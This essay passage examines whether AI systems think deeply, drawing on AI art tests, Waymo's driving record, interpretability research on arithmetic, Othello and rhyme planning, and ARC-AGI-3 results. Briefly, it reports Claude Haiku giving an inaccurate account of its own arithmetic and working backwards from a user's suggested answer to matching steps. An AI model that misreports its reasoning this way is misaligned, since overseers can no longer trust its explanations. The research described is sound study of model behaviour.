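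Alexander also asked people for their favourite picture, which tests preference. The two most popular were by AI, as were six of the top ten. Among the 1,278 participants who said they utterly loathed AI art, the top two were still by AI, as were five of the top ten.

Alexander acknowledged that the test favored AI in some respects. He threw out AI pictures with garbled writing or misshapen hands and avoided the glossy look that many people associate with AI. Most of the best-liked AI pictures were Impressionist, and the set included only one human Impressionist painting. People had also selected the AI pictures for their quality, so the pictures partly reflected human taste. But Alexander also left out human pictures that would have been easy to identify, such as those with writing in them. Picture programs have improved a lot since then and would need less human selection.

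Some people were better at telling AI pictures from human ones. Professional artists averaged 66%, and five participants got 49 of the 50 right, which is practically impossible by luck. Alexander particularly liked an AI picture of a ruined gateway, but an artist friend explained what was wrong with it. She said the ornaments didn't resemble anything, even in worn-down form, and one column had a sort of doorway that the other lacked. In real pictures, she said, the details have a logic to them. Her complaint would fit a patch mosaic, in which each part goes well with its neighbours but nobody has decided what the whole thing is. The program that made the gateway picture was much larger than the ones Kamb and Ganguli explained, so it may not have worked the same way.

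The same seems to be happening in writing. Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) reports a study in which AI stories did better than human ones, and Figueiredo and colleagues mention research in which readers struggled to recognise AI poetry. A story or poem may take more planning than a small picture, and language models sometimes choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

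### Is imitation an achievement?

Someone could accept all these results and still deny that the programs have achieved anything as artists. Human forgers have fooled experts too, as Han van Meegeren did in his day with his fake Vermeers. In *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, Sumner finds these fakes far inferior to Vermeer's masterpieces and says even a mediocre critic can now see the difference. If that is right, people may also become better at spotting AI work, and some of what they like today may look poor in fifty years. A forger, however skilled, also has the great advantage of working in a style someone else invented.

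In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz endorses a different objection from the writer Max Read, that Alexander's quiz measures reactions to image files stripped of their context. People value a painting partly for the experience of standing in front of it and knowing who made it and why. This seems true, and it would explain why a label can spoil a song that people were enjoying. But the objection is about why people value art, not what kind of thinking it takes to make it. If a painting matters because a person lived through something and painted it, a program can't supply that, however deep its cognition is.

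Cope defended EMI by arguing that human composers, too, very rarely invent new sounds and mostly recombine sounds they have heard before. Hofstadter answered that programs like EMI lacked a "motivating core", the drive that people get from a lifetime of experience.

Cope is probably right that human composers also recombine existing material. If recombining disqualified a work from being art, little human art would qualify. But composers also choose what to combine and when to abandon a habit, and their aims can shape those choices. According to The Independent, Stravinsky once remarked that when a computer had quantified his musical characteristics, he would try to do something different. EMI couldn't make such a decision, since its rules preserve a composer's signatures. When Cope used material from EMI to get past his block and finish the opera, he decided what the opera needed.

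### Has AI founded a style?

AI's record is weakest in founding styles. One AI picture in Alexander's test showed a bird, and he remarked that he had never seen a person make that exact type of weird bird. But one odd picture isn't a style, and nobody seems to have started painting birds like it. The look of pictures from OpenAI's program DALL-E is a better candidate, since many people recognise it at once, but they mostly complain about it, and artists try to avoid it.

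AI songs have had some commercial success without being new in this sense. KIOS reports that two AI acts, Xania Monet and Breaking Rust, have reached the Billboard charts. Monet's songs are R&B, an established style, and a human poet, Telisha Jones, writes the lyrics. There is no clear case so far of human artists adopting a style that a program originated.

This doesn't show that founding a style requires deep cognition, because developers have mostly trained programs to imitate existing work. A diffusion model is trained to restore human pictures, so any departure from them counts as an error. AlphaGo Zero found new sequences of moves because its training rewarded whatever won, however strange it looked. To train a program to find a good new style, developers would need a way to score styles nobody has seen, and the only judges available are people, who often dislike new styles at first.

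A style could also emerge by selection, without anyone intending it. Kilov favours a theory of creativity in which people produce many ideas almost blindly and keep the few that work. Tens of thousands of AI tracks a day provide plenty of blind variation, and a few may contain the beginnings of something musicians would want to copy. But someone would have to hear those tracks and recognise what was good about them, and hardly anyone listens to them at present.

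## Driving: an easy-looking task that took longer than expected

Chess, Go and short imitations of Mozart all turned out to need less thought than many experts had supposed, but driving turned out to need more. It looked easy because almost any adult, including people who are bad at chess, can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, and because early self-driving cars improved quickly. By September 2012, Google's experimental cars had gone about 50,000 miles without the person at the wheel having to step in for safety.

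### The forecasts

When California's governor signed a law on testing driverless cars in 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people would experience them (Mountain View Voice, 2012). MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reported a more cautious prediction from Brin, that the cars would be commercially available within a decade. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who directed Google's driverless car project, said his goal was for his 12-year-old son not to need a driver's licence. Fortune (2015) took this to mean about four years, since Californians can get a licence at 16.

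Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Brin's shorter forecast was about three years too early even for Phoenix, and most Americans still need a driving licence.

In 2016 an AI researcher offered to bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023. Most people he asked, including some who worked on the cars, thought this too optimistic, and he lost his bets. Waymo announced its ninth and tenth metropolitan areas, among others, in *Ready to Ride* (February 2026), about two and a half years after his deadline. These forecasts missed by less than Simon's forecast for chess, which was off by thirty years, and progress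 on driving seems slow mainly because people had thought the task was easy.

### What 99.9% means on the road

Suppose a car meets one new situation per mile and handles 99.9% of them correctly. On a ten-mile trip, it has a 99% chance (0.999^10) of making no mistakes, so it would do well in a demonstration. But it would average one mistake every 1,000 miles, or about twelve a year if it drove as much as a typical American.

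In 2022 American police recorded 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, which is one for every 300,000 miles that a vehicle travels. If every mistake caused a crash, the imaginary car would crash about 300 times as often as people do, and it would need to handle 99.9997% of situations to match them. Most mistakes do no harm, but if even one in a hundred caused a crash, the car would still do three times worse than the police figures. (About half of all crashes go unreported, so the true gap would be smaller.)

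Waymo's fleet was driving about four million miles a week in early 2026. Under the same assumption of one new situation per mile, a fleet of that size would make this many mistakes:

| Situations handled correctly | Miles per mistake | Mistakes per week |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 400 |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | 40 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | 4 |

Moving down the table is hard because the last 0.1% consists of many different problems. There might be 10,000 kinds of odd event, each happening once in ten million miles. Together they would cause a mistake every 1,000 miles, but fixing one kind would remove only one mistake in 10,000. A test fleet that drove a million miles a year would encounter a given kind only once every ten years, on average.

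A person would wait about 800 years for one such event, but people can cope with most of them because they know a lot that they didn't learn by driving. Nobody needs to practise with burning trucks to know that it's a bad idea to drive past one. If a system can't transfer knowledge this way, its engineers have to find the odd events and deal with them more or less one at a time.

### How a Waymo car works

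A Waymo car measures distances with lasers (lidar), reads signs and traffic lights with cameras, and uses radar to track speeds and to detect objects through rain and fog. It also carries a detailed map, so its computer can devote its processing to whatever has changed since the map was made.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the car's software turns sensor readings into a path. One neural network quickly combines the readings to identify what is around the car. A slower one, which handles both images and language, helps with rare scenes. Waymo trained the slower network using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and then trained it further on driving data. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the fast network may find room to pass, while the slow one can signal that the car should turn around. Another network uses the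 output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. A separate system checks the path before the car follows it.

Waymo's researchers have also predicted traffic much as a language model predicts text. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes a model that treats small movements as words and a vehicle's path as a sentence. Driving is like a conversation in that each driver responds to the others. Performance improves with a bigger model, more data and more computation at run time.

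Waymo uses large general models only to supply hints, not to drive the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that models combining vision and language reason well about strange scenes but are too slow for real-time control and have a poor sense of space. Waymo also avoids using a single network that turns camera images directly into steering, because engineers would struggle to tell how it made its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot "hit refresh".

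Waymo does much of the training in simulation, where other traffic reacts to the car and the system receives rewards and penalties for its driving. Another AI system looks for bad driving, both in simulation and on real roads, and Waymo trains the car on better alternatives. The largest networks run too slowly for use in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. Training in simulation resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-play, but AlphaGo Zero had the major advantage of practising on a perfect copy of Go. A driving simulator only approximates how people behave and may leave out events that nobody has thought of.

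Driverless cars can get advice from a remote human assistant when their software is uncertain what to do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which give over 400,000 rides a week. That allows less than two minutes of human attention per ride, so the assistants can't be doing most of the driving. Waymo stresses that the car can reject their advice, but Senator Markey's office reported that a federal investigation of one incident cast doubt on companies' claims that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

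### The record in late 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

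The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates. Waymo weights them toward the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about 74%. But the human drivers include drunk and exhausted ones, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person. The human figures also exclude freeways, and the cities involved get little snow.

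The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that the driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

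Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. It is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. This pattern would be expected if much of the benefit comes from constant attention, since an attentive driver can avoid running a red light but often can't avoid being hit from behind.

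The cars have done worse on freeways. When Waymo's freeway service began in November 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that seven cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May 2026. Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled the whole fleet to change the software, and resumed the rides in July.

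On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide. The construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) counts eleven entries into closed freeway lanes since 1 October. Waymo was still working on a fix when it issued another recall on 20 November.

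Waymo still operates on city streets, where Freedom Bunker quotes the company as giving "over half a million trips each week".

### Common sense, reliability or data

Some of the cars' failures seem to show a lack of common sense. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* mentions a car that crashed after following a police officer's directions, when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A person would assume the officer was still there. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a notice from the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing. Most of the school bus violations the regulator is now investigating happened after Waymo installed a fix. This is reminiscent of KataGo, which learned to handle the rings in its training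 and then lost to slightly different ones.

The construction zone incidents are harder to interpret. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the earlier ones: the cars failed to recognise the zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, a car might have recognised the closure but weighed the risks badly.

Driving may need common sense, but a car evidently doesn't need as much as a person has to be safer than the average driver on city streets. Waymo's cars get some general knowledge from Gemini and some help from people, and the crash figures don't measure how much worse the cars would do without either. So the deployment is strong evidence that city driving doesn't require general intelligence in the car, but weaker evidence that specialised driving patterns alone are enough.

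The delay may instead be due to reliability standards, which are much higher for driving than for games or art. People accept an image generator that spoils one picture in a thousand, and KataGo remains useful to professionals even though a known trick beats it. Brin said in 2012 that 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention was "not good enough", and that self-driving cars would rightly face more scrutiny than human drivers. If the public had accepted that level of reliability, his forecast might have come true.

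This explanation fits the history well, but it isn't entirely separate from depth. A stricter standard makes rarer situations matter, and stored patterns are most likely to fail in those situations, so the task requires more depth. One way to tell the explanations apart is to look at what reduces the failures. If more driving and simulation steadily remove them, reliability was the main obstacle. If similar failures keep returning after each fix, the system probably lacks a concept. The crash record on city streets looks more like a reliability problem, and the school bus failures look more like a missing concept.

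Slow regulation explains less of the delay. California passed its law on testing in 2012, and this November's freeway ban was a response to the cars' mistakes. Lack of data probably mattered more. Waymo considers fully driverless miles irreplaceable, but it couldn't collect many until its cars were safe enough to drive alone. Still, 271 million miles would take one person over 20,000 years to drive. Needing anything like that much experience would itself be a sign that the system learns inefficiently, which is how Chollet would define a lack of intelligence.

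In Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that people had expected machine learning to be good at driving, and were unpleasantly surprised when "the last 0.1% of driving conditions" proved hard for shallow techniques. He thought that in 2014 driving would have seemed a more likely next success than Go, partly because it was worth more money. His description of driving was fair in 2021, when Waymo's public driverless service was confined to Phoenix. Since then, larger networks, more driving and more simulation have solved much of the 0.1% on city streets, and all of these extend methods that already existed.

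So Yudkowsky's remark works better as an explanation of the delay than as a claim about what such methods can't do. But the cars' success doesn't prove that shallow cognition was enough, because larger networks may learn some deeper methods, as Leela's network learned to look ahead. Some of the 0.1% also remains unsolved. When Brin rode in Google's car in 2012, he had to take over in construction zones, and construction zones are the main reason Waymo's cars are off the freeways today.

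## Language models: stored patterns, rules of thumb and something more

Language models did more than people had expected, and sooner, while self-driving cars took longer. In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what GPT-3's abilities showed.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky first discussed GPT-3, Ngo said that it could do a range of reasoning tasks while "not being very agentic", meaning that it hardly pursued goals. He took this as some evidence that an AI could become far better than people at mathematics without wanting anything in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 wasn't agentic, but he thought this was because it relied on "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". He thought training had not reached the deeper problem-solving patterns that would make a system both a better thinker and more of an agent.

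GPT-3's breadth had also surprised Yudkowsky. Years earlier he had debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many specific fields. GPT-3 had a simpler design than Yudkowsky had thought necessary and generalised across more fields than he had argued such a system would.

In October, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find a prediction they disagreed on. Ngo asked about a later GPT that could debate a professor of economics and hold its own. Yudkowsky replied that if the model got its points from the internet, it would be like someone with a very good memory who had read the argument the day before, with no more talent for science than that person. He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not write sensible and correct science papers, and his answer for GPT-5 was "largely 'nope'". He had already said he doubted that adding more layers would by itself produce a GPT-6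 with true general intelligence. Ngo thought it plausible that GPT-3, and more so GPT-4, would talk about advanced science better than an unintelligent person could.

Ngo's modest prediction came true, and Yudkowsky was right about GPT-4. Yudkowsky's doubt about adding layers was never tested on its own, because developers soon also began rewarding models for solving problems in writing. That is roughly the kind of training he thought GPT-3 had lacked.

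### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers have since looked inside language models to see how they get their answers. Simple arithmetic is a good place to start because we know a general method for it. To add 36 and 59, children learn to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The same rules work for numbers of any length.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several models use simple rules when they answer sums immediately. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), they located the parts of each network that affect its answers, then examined individual neurons, the small units that make up a layer. A fairly small set of neurons did most of the computation, and each followed one of these rules. One neuron, for example, responded when the result was between 4 and 6, and the answers it promoted most strongly included "5", "05" and "005".

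No single rule is enough to give the answer, but several together can be. For 36 + 59, one neuron might boost every number in the nineties, another every number that ends in 5, and a third every number from 80 to 96. Only 95 gets all three boosts. Nikankin's team called this a bag of heuristics, a large collection of partial rules that together give mostly right answers with no single underlying method. These rules explained most of the models' accuracy, even early in training.

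In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a substitute for the model out of 30 million "features", units that often stand for something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". They traced which features led to an answer, then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

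Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum by adding about 36 to about 60 to get something near 92. Another uses only the last digits, where a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 favours answers ending in 5. Suppose the rough path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer must be 95, and the model doesn't have to carry. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing, separately from learning to add.

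The feature for 6 and 9 is useful beyond sums written with a plus sign. For instance, it helps the model work out in which year a journal published a given volume. This is modest abstraction, since one component serves many situations. But the method doesn't extend well to longer numbers. The rough path only has to be accurate to within several per cent for two-digit sums, but for six-digit sums it would have to be accurate to about one part in 100,000, or the model would need more paths for the middle digits. Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that many people at the tenth percentile of intelligence could learn to multiply six-digit numbers on paper if somebody paid them well, and so beat GPT-3. The procedure they would use is the same for numbers of any length.

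There is also evidence that language models use a more orderly method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. A number's height on the helix reflects its size, and its angle reflects its place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit. The models seem to add by combining angles, much as one adds hours on a clock. On a dial with ten marks, moving 6 marks from zero and then 9 more ends at 5, the last digit of 15. The same procedure works for every pair of digits, so it is closer to an algorithm than to a list of remembered cases.

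These accounts may describe the same mechanism. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 could be one part of a dial, and a researcher who examined each part alone would see only separate rules. If so, finding heuristics in individual neurons does not rule out that the model as a whole uses a more general method.

### A hidden board and a city of impossible streets

Arithmetic offers little of a world to model, so researchers turned to Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any line of enemy discs they trap between two of their own. Three years before proposing their definition of a world model, Li and colleagues trained a small language-model-style network to predict the next move in 20 million random games. Its training data contained only lists of moves such as "C5", without the board or the rules.

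The trained network chose an illegal move about once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers also trained a network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It still almost never made an illegal move in games with that opening, so it could not have been remembering those games.

They then trained a second, simpler network to read the board from the first one's internal numbers, and it correctly identified the state of about 98% of squares. To find out whether the first network used this information, they altered its internal numbers as if one disc had changed colour. Its predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, averaging about 0.1 mistakes per position, compared with about 2.7 without the change. This worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game. By their later definition, the network had learned a world model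 and used it.

That definition also guards against crediting a network with a map that its input already contains. Counting which words appear near each other in text is enough to produce a rough map of relationships such as those between countries and their capitals. An Othello board is harder to work out from the list of moves, because a single move can flip discs in several directions.

But a network can represent the board and still compute it by rules of thumb. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others found many neurons that each followed a narrow rule, updating a few particular squares when certain conditions held. They found no sign of a single rule for flipping a line of discs anywhere on the board, though people can state that rule in a sentence.

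Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 how badly such a collection can fail. They trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and usually found a valid route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by one network's answers, it was full of streets that don't exist, some running in impossible directions or passing over others. When they closed 1% of the streets, which a person with a map would drive around, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

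Networks trained on random wandering through the city coped with detours much better than those trained on efficient routes, although none had a coherent map. In Othello, too, a network trained on random games formed a more accurate model of the rules than one trained on games between strong players. Good drivers and good players rarely get into odd situations, so their records contain few examples from which a network could learn to handle them. KataGo's self-play games probably left out rings for much the same reason. The failures are therefore stronger evidence about what a network learned from a particular set of examples than about what networks of this type can learn.

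### Choosing the rhyme first

Language models produce one word at a time. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether they plan beyond the next word by having the model Haiku complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's second line compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit and ended with the word "rabbit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a last word that fitted the sense and the rhyme.

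Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model ended the line with "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. So the planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The same change had no effect at any other point, which suggests that Haiku settles the rhyme at the line break.

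This is planning at run time, about half a dozen words ahead. Nobody designed it into Haiku, just as nobody designed the chess network to represent a later move before choosing the first. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku often writes without planning ahead or their method misses some of its plans.

They also found reasoning in steps. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could recall a similar sentence, or work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Haiku did both at once. Its Dallas features activated its Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin", while a more direct shortcut linked Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Using features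 for places that aren't American states also worked, but these sometimes had to be activated more strongly, so the mechanism is general but works better in some cases than others.

These are good experiments because the interventions changed the answers in the predicted way. But they are selected successes. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Haiku is also a small model from 2024. The findings show that a language model can contain memorised shortcuts, reasoning in steps and short plans at once, but not how much of its ability comes from each.

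### One pass or many

A model can take only a limited number of steps before it writes each word. In one pass, information moves up through the layers and never back down, so a network with 100 layers can do at most about 100 rounds of processing one after another, however many calculations it does in parallel in each round.

A model can get past this limit by writing out its working. Each new word becomes input to the first layer, so the next pass can build on a result that the previous pass reached in its last layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 words of working before its answer goes through 100,000 rounds of computation in sequence.

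William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this idea into theorems in 2023. They considered transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. In a single pass, such a network can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems in a fixed number of rounds however long the input is, provided that the circuit can get wider as the input grows. If the network can first write out a number of steps that grows as a power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a power of *n*.

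Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and gives you a long list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all the cups. Most computer scientists believe that no circuit with a fixed number of rounds can find the ball for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. But if you write down where the ball is after each shuffle, you only need to work out one shuffle at a time.

The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it is easy to overstate. A network could combine 1,024 shuffles in ten rounds by merging them in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. A network with 100 layers would therefore have room for any list it is likely to be given. The limit matters more for tasks that nobody knows how to split up like this, such as following a computer program in which each step depends on what the last one left in memory. But multiplication is in TC⁰, so GPT-3's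 failure at six-digit multiplication reflected what it had learned in training, not an absolute limit on networks of its type.

The positive half likewise shows only that some network could solve these problems by writing out steps, not that training will find that network. The steps a model writes may also differ from how it got its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that when a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation, Haiku sometimes started from the suggestion and worked backwards to steps that led to it.

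Still, written reasoning makes a model deeper in at least one sense, since later steps depend on earlier ones. A model can also use it to plan, by trying an approach and backtracking when it fails. Each step may be just a learned rule of thumb, in which case the model would resemble Yudkowsky's imagined scientist who has thousands of shallow thoughts a minute.

### "Basically incapable of deep thinking"

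In *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking* (2025), Lunt argued that models that reason in writing, which were already common, still lacked something important. Lunt defined deep thinking as the computationally intensive search that produces new insights, and shallow thinking as the use of existing insights. By this definition, a model that follows a long chain of familiar steps is still thinking shallowly. So is AlphaGo Zero when it plays a game, because it did its deep thinking in training, which Lunt estimated took 10 to 100 billion times as much computation as playing.

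Lunt claimed that language models are "basically incapable of deep thinking because of their architecture". Their layers detect known patterns, and their adjustable numbers stay fixed while they work, so they can't learn from a problem as they go. A model could in theory teach itself chess by writing out thousands of games and noting the lessons, but Lunt thought this would take an absurd amount of time and money. When a model does solve a hard problem, it may be using an insight that someone already worked out and put on the internet.

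Lunt proposed testing models on randomly generated games, for which nobody could have insights in advance, but thought they would so obviously fail that there was no point in trying. After a reader suggested using newly invented board games, Lunt held a small tournament with three familiar games and three new ones. The players were four OpenAI models, a program that moved at random, and some friends and relatives. Everyone played everyone else once at each game, so the highest possible score in a game was 5.

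| Game | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 | 5 |
| Fantastical Chess (new) | 4 | 4.5 |
| Go on a 9-by-9 board | 4 | 5 |
| Shove (new) | 5 | 4 |
| Four in a row | 5 | 4 |
| Hugs and Kisses (new) | 5 | 1 |

People did better at the more complex games and GPT-5 at the simpler ones, which Lunt took as support for the claim. GPT-5 could look a few moves ahead in a simple game, but in complex ones it gave pieces away and missed obvious wins. The evidence is thin, though, because GPT-5 played the human side only once in each game, and in every game except Hugs and Kisses, the opposite result in that match would have reversed their ranking. Lunt had also predicted that models would do worse at the new games than at the classic ones, because they could not have memorised strategies for the new games, but they did no worse. If anything, this is evidence against GPT-5 relying mainly on stored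 strategies.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a much larger test of the same kind. It is a set of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games use no language and need no outside knowledge beyond basic notions, such as what an object is. People had solved every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

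The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that on each level a system receives

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%, even though it finished the level. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players, so an average person would not have scored 100% either.

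But the early models did misunderstand the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Its analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, lists "True Local Effect, False World Model" as a common failure. That would also describe the networks that gave legal directions through Manhattan but had its street map wrong. Building in human knowledge didn't help much with new games. With software that people had written for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

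Within months, scores rose enormously.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard test | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November to December | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November to December | 70.3% | 100% |

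The 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own run. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzles. The main problem was memory, because the official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material when it ran out of space. Chollet accepted such settings as fair, as long as the developer had not made them for this test and every customer could use them.

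GPT-5.6 Sol was like the forgetful AI that Ngo imagined in 2021, except that its testers had taken its memory away. Anyone who used the 7.8% result to judge how deeply it could think would have mistaken its lack of memory for shallow thinking.

The recordings of GPT-6 Astra also partly show how it solved the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it made up a compact algebra for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which moves to make, in order. One of its plans reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the number attached to each verb stands for the colour of a moving part. When it could also write and run programs, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

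In 2021 Yudkowsky named "inventing new ways to represent your questions" as a mental step that required a depth GPT-3 lacked. GPT-6 Astra's notation is a small but real example. The model also learned how an unfamiliar game worked while playing it, by keeping notes and with its weights fixed, which answers much of Lunt's argument. Lunt had expected that kind of learning to need about a million times more computing power and more than ten years.

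With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. On average it used about half as many, so it did not succeed by trying everything. Under Chollet's definition, this kind of efficiency counts towards intelligence, at least within a game, although a model has read far more than any person before it makes its first move.

Opus 5 may also have been trained on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. Developers have known what the test looks like since its release, so they could have done this without seeing the hidden games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence of this from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics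 before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect these results if Opus 5 had learned how this kind of game usually works, whether or not it had also learned how to learn.

Training on similar puzzles can be enough to solve many puzzles of this kind. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test from the same series, uses still pictures instead of games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a network with only 76 million adjustable numbers, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the test's public leaderboard. A network that small can't store much knowledge about anything else. So a narrow system solved about a third of a test designed to measure general reasoning.

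The late-2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to explain in this way. Training on similar games would help a model guess what kinds of rules to look for, but it would still have to find the rules of the particular game and plan around them. Several companies' models now do this almost perfectly. They did less well when they could keep only their own written notes, and nobody has published a Witness score for GPT-6 Astra, which would show how much of its skill carries over to stranger games.

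The games also have fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it. Yudkowsky's list of deep steps included discarding one's original questions, which a game with a fixed goal seldom requires. ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra as generally intelligent, and it plans to release a successor benchmark in early 2027 with tasks that call for new ideas.

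## Mathematics: from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Unlike the rules of a puzzle game, famous open problems in mathematics were not designed for people to work out, and some have remained unsolved for a century or more despite repeated attempts. When Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about shallow thinking in October 2021, AI had solved none of the most famous open problems.

Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". He still expected mathematics to need new techniques, but thought they would differ less from the techniques used for Go than those had differed from the ones used for chess. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was shallower than science, but thought it was perhaps not as shallow as Go, and pointed out that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. He would have been astonished to learn that keeping up with the frontier of human mathematics is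 harder than developing nanotechnology.

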